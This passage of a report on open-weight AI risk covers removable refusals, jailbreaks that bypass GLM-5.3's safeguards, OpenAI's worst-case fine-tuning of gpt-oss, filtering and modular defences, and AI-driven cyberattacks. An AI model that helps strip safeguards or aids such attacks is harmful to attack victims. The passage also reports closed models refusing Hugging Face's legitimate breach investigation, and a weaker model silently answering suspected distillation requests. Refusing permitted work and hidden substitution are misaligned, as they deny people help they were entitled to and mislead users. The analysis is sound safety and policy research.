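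The organiser's note for METR proposes large trials about twice a year. The first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so no company could run one before every release. Companies would instead release models after cheaper tests and tighten the safeguards if a later trial found a problem. According to the note, this works only when a release can be reversed. Results from the Cambridge trial came out six months after it ended. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, so by the time the results were known, anyone could probably download a model as good as those in the trial.

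## What can no longer be controlled once the weights are public?

If a company learns six months after a release that its closed model helps beginners make viruses, it can still add a filter, ban particular customers or shut the model down. A developer that has published the weights has lost most of these options because, as AISI notes, monitoring, filtering and bans all require control over access to the model.

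| Safeguard | What the developer of a closed model can do | What is left after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Ask customers who they are | Nothing, for people who run their own copy |
| Monitoring | Look for suspicious patterns across many requests | Nothing, for people who run their own copy |
| Filters | Block dangerous questions and answers with a separate program | Only the filters that the person running the model chooses to use |
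| Bans | Cut off a customer | Nothing, for people who run their own copy |
| Patches | Correct the model for everyone at once | The developer can publish a better version, but the old one still works |
| Withdrawal | Shut the model down | Hosting sites can delete the files, but existing copies remain |
| Trained refusals | Teach the model to decline dangerous requests | The refusals stay until somebody removes them |
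| Filtered training data | Keep dangerous material out of training | The gap in the model's knowledge stays until somebody fills it |

Companies that rent out access to an open-weight model can restore some of the lost safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes Shieldstral, a small filter that the French company Mistral published for screening text and images. A hospital or school might choose to install it, but an attacker running the model would not.

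Safeguards on closed models can be bypassed too. When the non-profit Far.ai tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, it discovered hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards on many subjects. But the two companies can block any they learn about.

### Why refusals come off so easily

A model learns chemistry and biology during pre-training, from an enormous amount of text. Refusal training comes later, is brief by comparison and leaves most of that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities. Undoing the refusal training therefore takes far less training than teaching the model the subject from the beginning.

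People can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary encyclopedia text, one of the strongest available safeguards quickly stopped working. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own records might weaken its safeguards without noticing.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already carries thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, estimates that doing this to GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese model, costs about $1,200. The price hardly matters, because once one person has paid it, everyone else can download the result.

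### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Attackers don't always need to remove safeguards. In 2026, the safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an earlier model from the same developer, Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu). According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best American models at hacking and biology, and it refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

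The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a more mixed result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of a set of 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that asked for a working attack on a web browser's code without saying what it was for. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. The two evaluations probably differ because the testers worded their tasks differently. GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend heavily on whether a request sounds malicious, so an attacker could avoid many of them by not mentioning the purpose.

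CAISI left the model's built-in refusals in place, so its results show only how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2 by typing requests.

Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. The following month, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they compared a downloadable model with a closed one that had its full protections, some of which no published model could keep. Even perfect refusals would not have protected GLM-5.3 for long after its release.

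### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Since people can remove refusals, a developer learns little about the danger of publishing a model by counting how often it refuses. OpenAI tried a better method before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch.

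Researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it did as well as before on general science questions. They then trained one version further on biology and web browsing, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it was roughly level with o3 and about three to five points ahead of DeepSeek-R1. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in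 laboratory procedures.

The hacking version hardly improved. No version of gpt-oss could break through any of five simulated computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a copy of software at home, but would probably be noticed doing so on a bank's live system.

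OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would add little to what people could already do with other open-weight models, and published it. If anything, the comparison exaggerated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to those models, since Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss to be dangerous. But they may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because they used fairly small sets of training examples and simple tools. OpenAI also wanted to release the model, and it chose the tests and the threshold for what counted as too dangerous.

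The result applies only to a model of that strength. The same fine-tuning could make a stronger model much more dangerous, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the "High" level. They also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could lead to a dangerous model. A developer who compares a new model only with its latest open-weight rivals would approve every release.

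*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports a similar check on a newer open model. The developers removed the model's refusals and found that it gave no useful help with military technology or terrorism in the cases they tried. That is reassuring about Apertus, but a model can also pass such a test because it isn't very capable.

### Can training make a model resist tampering?

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. O'Brien and colleagues did not use the best-known version because it was expensive and hard to run reliably. Earlier tests had found that it resisted real attacks poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

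Circuit breaking, a safeguard that tries to scramble a model's internal processing whenever a dangerous subject comes up, failed in testing after harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia text. As of August 2025, attackers could undo every such safeguard with at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one round of corrections to the weights.

Their own approach was to keep the dangerous material out of pre-training, so that the model would have nothing to recover. They listed terms common in papers on risky biology and discarded every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of all documents. In a milder version, they used a small language model to check some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

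O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights this way and tested them on harmless questions that serve as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on the remaining questions, and about as well on other subjects.

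They then attacked the models with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about risky biology. The filtered models still resisted substantially, withstanding over ten times as much fine-tuning as the earlier safeguards.

That is a large improvement, but the attack took only 17 hours on two chips. At $3 an hour for each chip, it would cost about $100, so an attacker could afford to continue much longer. Good training material may be harder to get. The collection that O'Brien and colleagues used in the attack contained only stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and it was part of a project that cost more than $200,000. A state weapons programme could assemble more dangerous material, but a lone attacker might not be able to.

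OpenAI's experience seems to contradict these results. It roughly halved the biology in some of gpt-oss's training data, and the model did as well in biology as a similar one trained on the full amount. This is probably because half of a very large collection still teaches a model most of what is in it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on the subject.

### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

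A filtered model can still use dangerous information someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read each paper's summary first. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

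O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right papers could read them, so the model may not add much. This applies more to a trained biologist than to a beginner, who might need the model to explain them.

Filtering also works better on facts than on behaviour. Other researchers found that removing abusive text from the training data did not reliably stop models from producing abuse, probably because rudeness requires no specialised knowledge. Hacking is difficult to filter because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. The ability to escape human control does not come from any particular set of documents, so a developer could not remove it by deleting a subject. Filtering is therefore a promising defence against biological weapons, but a poor one against the kind of AI that supporters of a ban fear most.

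O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false biology, hoping to confuse them. This had no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the risky questions.

### Removable modules

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including people who work on vaccines. A developer could train a separate model for each group of users, but that would be far too expensive for frontier models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper way. The team, mostly from the companies AE Studio and Anthropic, built models with a large shared core and a small extra module for each sensitive subject.

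When such a model is trained on a virology paper, the corrections always change the virology module but change the core only about half the time. Much of the model's knowledge of virology therefore ends up in the module, which the developer can delete with little damage to the rest of the model.

In the main experiment, the models had 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training the model on its subject. One training run replaced five, because the developer could keep any one of the modules or none.

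The method did better than filtering when only half of the training text had subject labels, which matters because no developer can label trillions of words perfectly. After deletion, the models predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. Filtered models did as well as one that had completed 85%, because they had learned from all the unlabelled sensitive text. The 60% figure measures how well the models predicted text, not how much virology they kept, since much of what helps to predict a virology paper is ordinary English.

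The evidence is still thin. Roland and colleagues attacked their models with about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a bigger attack to recover some of the lost ability. Their largest model had 5 billion weights. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could help with a dangerous task. They also don't know whether post-training would undo the separation. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in any model it sells.

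Modules that can be switched on or off would suit closed models better than open ones. The developer of a closed model could switch on a virology module for approved vaccine researchers and leave it off for everyone else. A developer that published the weights would have to delete the module first, because otherwise anyone could switch it on. The published model would be safer, but vaccine researchers who downloaded it would lack the module too.

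### How much hardware does an attacker need?

People who download a model still have to run it, and the largest ones are too big for a home computer. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. Users can shrink a model by rounding each weight to one of 16 possible values, which takes half a byte and usually costs some accuracy. Kimi K3 then needs

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

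of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 17.5 of them. A user would need at least 18, plus some working memory for the text the model is processing.

At 2025 prices, 18 H100s would cost about $560,000, which a university or a successful ransomware gang could afford. Renting them at $2 an hour per chip would cost $864 a day, or about $6,000 a week. Many individuals could pay for a day, and almost any organised group could pay for a month. CAISI used cloud-based chips to test GLM-5.2.

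| Model | Weights | Memory at half a byte each | Fewest 80-gigabyte chips | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 | $864 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 5 | $240 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 | $48 |
| Small model distilled from R1 | 8 billion | 4 GB | None; a laptop will do | – |

The figures leave out working memory, so Kimi K3 would probably need more than 18 chips in practice. But newer chips have more memory, and ten Nvidia H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, could just hold Kimi K3. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of sixteen H100s. Ten H200s calculate no faster than ten H100s, so their owner would stay below that limit if inspectors counted chips by speed.

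Hardware limits how much an attacker can do with a published model more than it limits who can use one. A person with 18 rented chips can run Kimi K3, but not the enormous number of copies that a large AI company can run. Chip rental companies could also check their customers' identities and cut off suspicious customers, which would restore a little of the control that publication removes, though not over people who own their chips.

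Distillation lowers the barrier further. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train a set of smaller models, including one with 8 billion weights that fits on an ordinary laptop. Wallace and colleagues cite a version of that model without refusals that was already online in 2025. A small distilled model is not a full substitute, because it usually knows fewer facts than the original and copes less well with long tasks. A closed developer can look for and ban customers who ask suspiciously large numbers of questions, but nobody can do that to someone distilling a published model on their own chips.

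### What could a developer show before publishing?

A developer could show how dangerous capable people can make its model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a proper assessment should cover the feasible ways a malicious person might modify the model. The company asked whether fine-tuning could raise gpt-oss to the "High" level, and whether its release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. An internal safety group reviewed the fine-tuning tests and agreed that the model stayed below that level.

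Özcan and colleagues of the think tank CFG call this approach sensible but object that OpenAI judged itself by its own rules. They also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. Outside testers could do the fine-tuning instead, with a budget and a danger level fixed before anyone knew the results. Anthropic thinks tests before release should settle whether open models are riskier than closed ones.

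A developer could also explain what it removed from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies said they filtered out harmful material, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how well the filtering had worked. A developer could also offer a model as a closed service for some months before publishing it, to see how people tried to misuse it while the developer could still respond. Z.ai's two weeks were probably too short for that.

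Testing can't prove that a published model is safe. If testers fail to make it dangerous, they have shown only that their methods didn't work, and someone with better training material or more patience may succeed. Tests also can't show who will download the model or what they will want from it.

The methods also improve after testing ends. In OpenAI's hacking tests, gpt-oss often failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on a promising approach too soon. Better software for running agents can reduce such mistakes without changing the weights. Anyone with a copy of gpt-oss can run it with today's software, and OpenAI can't recall those copies if the model does better than it did in 2025.

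## Do open-weight models help attackers more than defenders?

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss showed how dangerous a skilled team could make the model. They couldn't show how much harm its publication would cause, because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the model too. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and sources. They proposed answering six questions:

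1. What is the threat, and who would carry it out?
2. How much of this harm happens already, without open models?
3. How well do existing defences work?
4. What evidence is there that open models add to the harm?
5. How easily could defenders deal with the addition?
6. Which parts of the answer are uncertain or assumed?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, published in early 2024, concluded that research at the time was too thin to establish how much open models add to the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons and several other kinds of misuse. It argued that open models that find flaws in software added little risk, since attackers had other tools for this and defenders could use the same models. But it found that open image generators had made it much easier to create fake sexual images of real people.

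Models have become far better at hacking since then. Cyberattacks now provide the best evidence on marginal risk, because testers can measure hacking skill directly and real attacks leave traces. The biology trials, by contrast, mostly used closed models.

The answer depends heavily on what a release is compared with. The right comparison is with the best help attackers could otherwise get, including closed models with their safeguards on and any access that criminals can steal. Almost any release looks harmless next to the previous open-weight model, as Wallace and colleagues warned. It also looks harmless next to the best closed model, which is stronger, but attackers can't use that model freely because its developer filters requests and bans customers.

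### How far behind are open models at hacking?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute released its first public estimate of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking (the capability lag). The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two sets of tests.

The first set has 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight typically need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

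The other tests take place on simulated computer networks. In "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to one part of a company's network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier that was not among the best at hacking at the time.

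UK AISI put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The new range is for the best open-weight model on each test, and others are further behind. Barry's estimate of six to seven months is near the top of that range.

Open-weight models were also much cheaper to use:

| Models compared | Cost per short task | Cost of one long attempt on a network |
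|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (closed) | $15.17 | $85 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | $6.12 | $46 |
| Opus 4.5 (closed) | $12.50 | $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $0.28 | $1.19 |

The per-task costs include only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so each pair is compared on equal results. The network costs compare unequal results, because V4-Pro made less progress for its $1.19. All figures use the developers' advertised prices, and other companies that host the open models may charge more or less.

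The simulated networks had no staff or software defending them, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute also ran fewer network tests than short tasks, and it can't always tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. These limits make the comparison less certain. The testers also made little effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests, since V4-Pro refused tasks only occasionally and the testers then asked again.

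### The tests of Kimi K3

The study came too early to include Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by British and American government testers, found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading closed models. The testers used "The Last Ones" and also gave each model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, measuring how far it got towards a working attack.

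| Model | Average score on browser attacks | Attacks that could run any code | Average network step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading closed US models | 76% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 of 41 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 of 41 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access to them. A criminal can make up for a low success rate by trying many networks, although the failed attempts would also alert defenders.

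The table understates what Kimi K3 adds for an attacker. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which are on for ordinary customers, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. An attacker who can't get round the closed models' safeguards may therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason Kimi K3 is closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so training on Fable's answers would have provided few examples of such work. If this is right, a closed model's filters also slow the spread of hacking skills to models trained on its answers. But the evidence is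 circumstantial, and Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 less on hacking.

The strongest models have improved again since then. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported on 1 December that two AI models had solved the institute's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy. This network is more like a real target than "The Last Ones" because its designers planted no flaw in it, whereas "The Last Ones" has a deliberate route through it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". If open-weight models trail the best hacking models by four to seven months, one could match this result by mid-2027.

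### Why the lag matters for patching

When a closed model becomes able to find a new class of software flaws, its developer can give it to defenders first. They can then find flaws in their own software, write patches and get users to install them before attackers can download a model with the same skill. Defenders have at most as long as open-weight models take to catch up, and less if the closed model's safeguards fail first.

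In April 2026, Anthropic first offered its Mythos model only to a fixed group of companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they could repair their own systems, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). A public version called Fable 5 followed in June, with filters on its riskiest abilities.

Suppose users repair half of the remaining flaws every two months. After a lag of six to ten months, the 2025 range, between 13% and 3% of the flaws are left. After four to seven months, the 2026 range, between 25% and 9% are left. In this example, the shorter lag at least doubles the number of flaws that attackers can still use.

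Software makers have been repairing flaws quickly. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large companies now repaired hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand repairs in a month. Martin (2026) reported on 3 November, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks on such flaws. That is encouraging, but a repair protects only people who install it. It can also help attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. In December, the NCSC advised organisations to install repairs within hours.

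### The alarms over GPT-2 and GPT-4

The researcher Nathan Lambert thinks people have been too quick to assume that open-weight models will soon catch up with closed ones and cause a disaster. He wrote *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* for Interconnects when Anthropic announced Mythos and some people called for limits on open models. He recalled similar fears in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2, and in 2023, when it released GPT-4. The feared disasters did not follow, even though OpenAI published the full GPT-2 nine months after announcing it and people could download models stronger than GPT-4 by January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

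Lambert also disputed the assumption that the lag is fixed. He expected the best open-weight models to fall further behind in general ability, partly because larger models are harder to train and more expensive to run. He guessed that a model of Mythos's size would need about 100 H100 chips, costing around $10,000 a day. He thought such a model would help the best attackers but would not be like "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

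Two false alarms are good reason to distrust confident predictions about the next release. But GPT-2 could do little more than write a passable news story, so its safe publication is weak evidence about a model that can break into a company. Lambert partly accepts this. He called hacking a more tangible danger than the earlier ones and said it might make releasing models above some level of ability "morally grey". He was also less sure that open models would fall behind in hacking, because he thinks much of the skill comes from strong programming ability, which developers can teach with public code.

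He was right that the lag can change, but in the hacking tests it had shrunk. UK AISI warned against assuming that trend would continue, because nobody knew whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

Lambert's cost estimate is for someone who runs a whole model alone. Most people send requests to a hosting company that shares its chips among many customers, which is why a long attack attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost the equivalent of $1.19. An attacker who does this gives up some privacy and risks losing access, but avoids most of the expense.

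### The attacks of late 2026

As late as September, officials had seen no rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record pace of repairs, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). But on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the rise to attackers combining free hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to AI companies' models.

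The most widely used of these programs was ARTEX, which a Chinese security engineer published as a tool for authorised testing. A user connects a model and describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX creates a group of AI agents to pursue it. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces an FBI alert from November, which reports that attackers gained privileged access in under three hours in some intrusions. Attackers used ARTEX to steal personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Others broke into a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers.

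The engineer withdrew ARTEX in October and condemned its misuse. *The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere* (Cox, 2026) found that several people were still offering copies to anyone who wanted one the following month. The FBI cited a count of more than 1,600 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet. ARTEX is a program, not a model, but the engineer could not recall it, just as a developer cannot recall published weights.

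*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) links ARTEX to attacks on Japanese financial institutions as well, and reports that the attacks caused national scandals in Japan and South Korea. The FBI says attackers have used the program since at least August and lists targets in sectors including government, healthcare, energy and defence.

Governments use these models too. Hackers linked to the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI, according to research reported in Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). The timing makes it likely that AI helped, but the groups may also have received more staff or orders.

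### How much of this comes from published weights?

The best evidence comes from the FBI's alert. Investigators examined copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled and found that most used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, their low price and the lack of noticeable safeguards when a user described the work as authorised testing. ARTEX also works with Claude and GPT, but these are reasons for an attacker to choose the Chinese models instead.

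The attackers may have used DeepSeek's models without downloading any weights, because DeepSeek also sells access through its own service. The FBI doesn't distinguish those customers from people running their own copies. If most attackers used the service, a rule against publishing weights would have changed little, because DeepSeek could have kept its weights private and sold them the same help. Publication probably does keep prices low, since any hosting company can offer the same model, but nobody has measured how much this contributed to the attacks.

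Attackers also misuse closed models. Anthropic studied 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Greig reports that Amazon found groups stealing customers' keys to AI services and using them to pay for AI that searched for more keys. Without open models, some attackers would have put more effort into stealing keys.

The closed companies' figures can also mislead readers about where misuse is most common, because a company like Anthropic can count only the accounts it catches. Nobody can count the people misusing a downloaded model on their own computers, so a low number of recorded cases for these models would be poor evidence that misuse was rare.

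Many of the attacks also didn't require frontier skill. Martin reports that the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new, and that basic precautions could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A longer capability lag would have done little to prevent them, because the models attackers needed were already available.

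The evidence therefore suggests that open-weight models pose some marginal risk in hacking, more than Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues saw in 2024, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. The direct evidence is that attackers clearly prefer models whose developers also publish their weights. To estimate the risk from that preference, investigators would have to find out how attackers accessed the models and how many would have given up without access.

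### The case for openness

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the most prominent defence of open models, appeared on 24 July, when American officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese ones. More than 200 companies and organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The signatories accept that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that prohibiting publication would make society less safe.

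The most direct argument for open-weight models is that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need similarly capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. A company with its own copy of a model can adapt it to its systems, and many separate teams can search for flaws and repair them.

The signatories also want outsiders to be able to examine the models that society relies on. Anyone with the skill can study an open model and may find failures that only the developer could notice in a closed one. UK AISI agrees that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights. The research on filtering, tamper resistance and removing refusals would have been much harder without that access.

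The signatories' comparison with open-source software is weaker. Programmers can find and repair a fault in published source code, but nobody can read a model's weights that way, and attackers can keep using an old copy after a fault is fixed. Publishing the weights helps researchers find a model's faults but makes it harder to correct them in every copy.

The signatories' economic argument is that open-weight models let customers switch suppliers, keep their data private and avoid paying frontier prices for simple work. A hospital with its own copy can also rely on the model staying the same, because the developer can't change or withdraw it.

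### A model of one's own in an emergency

Hugging Face, which also signed the letter, had needed an open model a few days earlier, while investigating the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its staff wanted AI to help them reconstruct the break-in from a long log of the attackers' actions. They first tried leading closed models. Fortune (2026) later reported that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish people investigating an attack from people planning one.

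Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. The model helped staff establish the order of events, list the passwords and keys that the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, when it would usually have taken days. Because the model ran on the company's machines, staff could analyze the log without sending the stolen credentials in it to an outside service.

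This is a strong example for the letter's signatories, particularly because the attackers were closed models whose developer had switched off their refusals. Keeping those models' weights private did not stop the attack, and access to a model with published weights helped contain it. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an emergency, but it also says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

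AI companies could partly solve the problem of telling attackers from defenders by approving trusted defenders in advance, as Anthropic did with Mythos. That would help a large company with a security team more than a small one that suddenly discovers an intrusion. GLM-5.2 didn't solve the problem either, since CAISI found that it will help attackers too.

### Who decides who gets access?

Avoiding concentration of power is a separate reason to support open models, and it would still apply even if those models gave attackers a small advantage. If only a few companies have powerful AI, those companies and the governments that regulate them can decide who may use it.

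The Stimson Center gives two examples from June 2026. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it used a weaker model to answer requests that looked like distillation attempts, without telling the user. Researchers objected, and the company apologised and made the switch visible. Days later, the White House restricted foreigners' access to Fable and Mythos after learning of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic found the rule so hard to apply that it withdrew both models from everyone. Customers therefore lost access, which could not have happened with models they had downloaded.

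The June withdrawal also shows the advantage of closed models in an emergency. If Fable had been about to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic could have switched it off. But the same power could be used to withdraw a useful model for bad reasons, so people's views on it depend partly on how much they trust the government and the company.

The Stimson Center recommends putting money and attention into stronger defences, and it criticises the Trump administration for proposing to cut the main American cyber defence agency's budget by $700 million. The recommendation fits the NCSC's finding that basic precautions would stop most attacks. But stronger defences don't require unrestricted publication, and a government could pay for both better defences and safety tests.

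Open weights also spread power less widely than their supporters sometimes suggest. Anyone can copy a finished model, but only a few companies can train the next one. The best open models come from a handful of Chinese developers, who could stop publishing them.

### Amodei's reply, and what each side stands to gain

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days later, Dario Amodei replied in a statement on the company's website. He agreed that open models widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. He described open models without dangerous abilities as a public good, and denied that Anthropic had ever wanted to ban open models as a category. He also thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to stop attacks, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be planning them.

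Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that giving everyone powerful AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he thinks attackers may have the advantage. He wants safety tests for all capable models, and thinks China might agree to them because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

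Both sides have money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open models. The software company Replit, another signatory, builds its products on other companies' models, and its president said that Chinese competition could put pressure on prices. OpenAI may want to discourage the government from deciding which models companies can offer. Lambert's newsletter business signed too. OpenAI and Google also gave up little by signing, because the letter doesn't oblige them to publish their best models.

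Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would benefit if testing rules delayed cheaper open ones. Amodei also wants action against large-scale distillation and tighter limits on China's supply of chips, and both would hold back some of Anthropic's strongest competitors. He says protecting the company from competition has never been his goal. These interests don't make either side wrong, but they are a reason to check each side's claims against independent evidence.

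The independent evidence on hacking currently supports Amodei's doubts. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defence is not yet reliable enough for organisations to trust.

Publishing a model probably adds to attackers' advantage. Most large defenders can already buy access to closed models that are stronger than any open one, while attackers have to trick those models, steal access or use something else. A published model therefore gives more new ability to attackers than to a bank with a security team. Among defenders, it most helps those who lack good access to closed models, such as small organisations, people in countries that American companies don't serve, and investigators whose requests set off the closed models' filters. The balance could change if open models became widely used for finding and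 repairing flaws, or if AI companies kept restricting legitimate security work.

Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle whether access favours attackers or defenders. Testing can answer only part of that question, because testers can measure whether a model can break into a network but not how many organisations will have fixed their systems by the time attackers start using it.

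## What have governments done or proposed about building and publishing?

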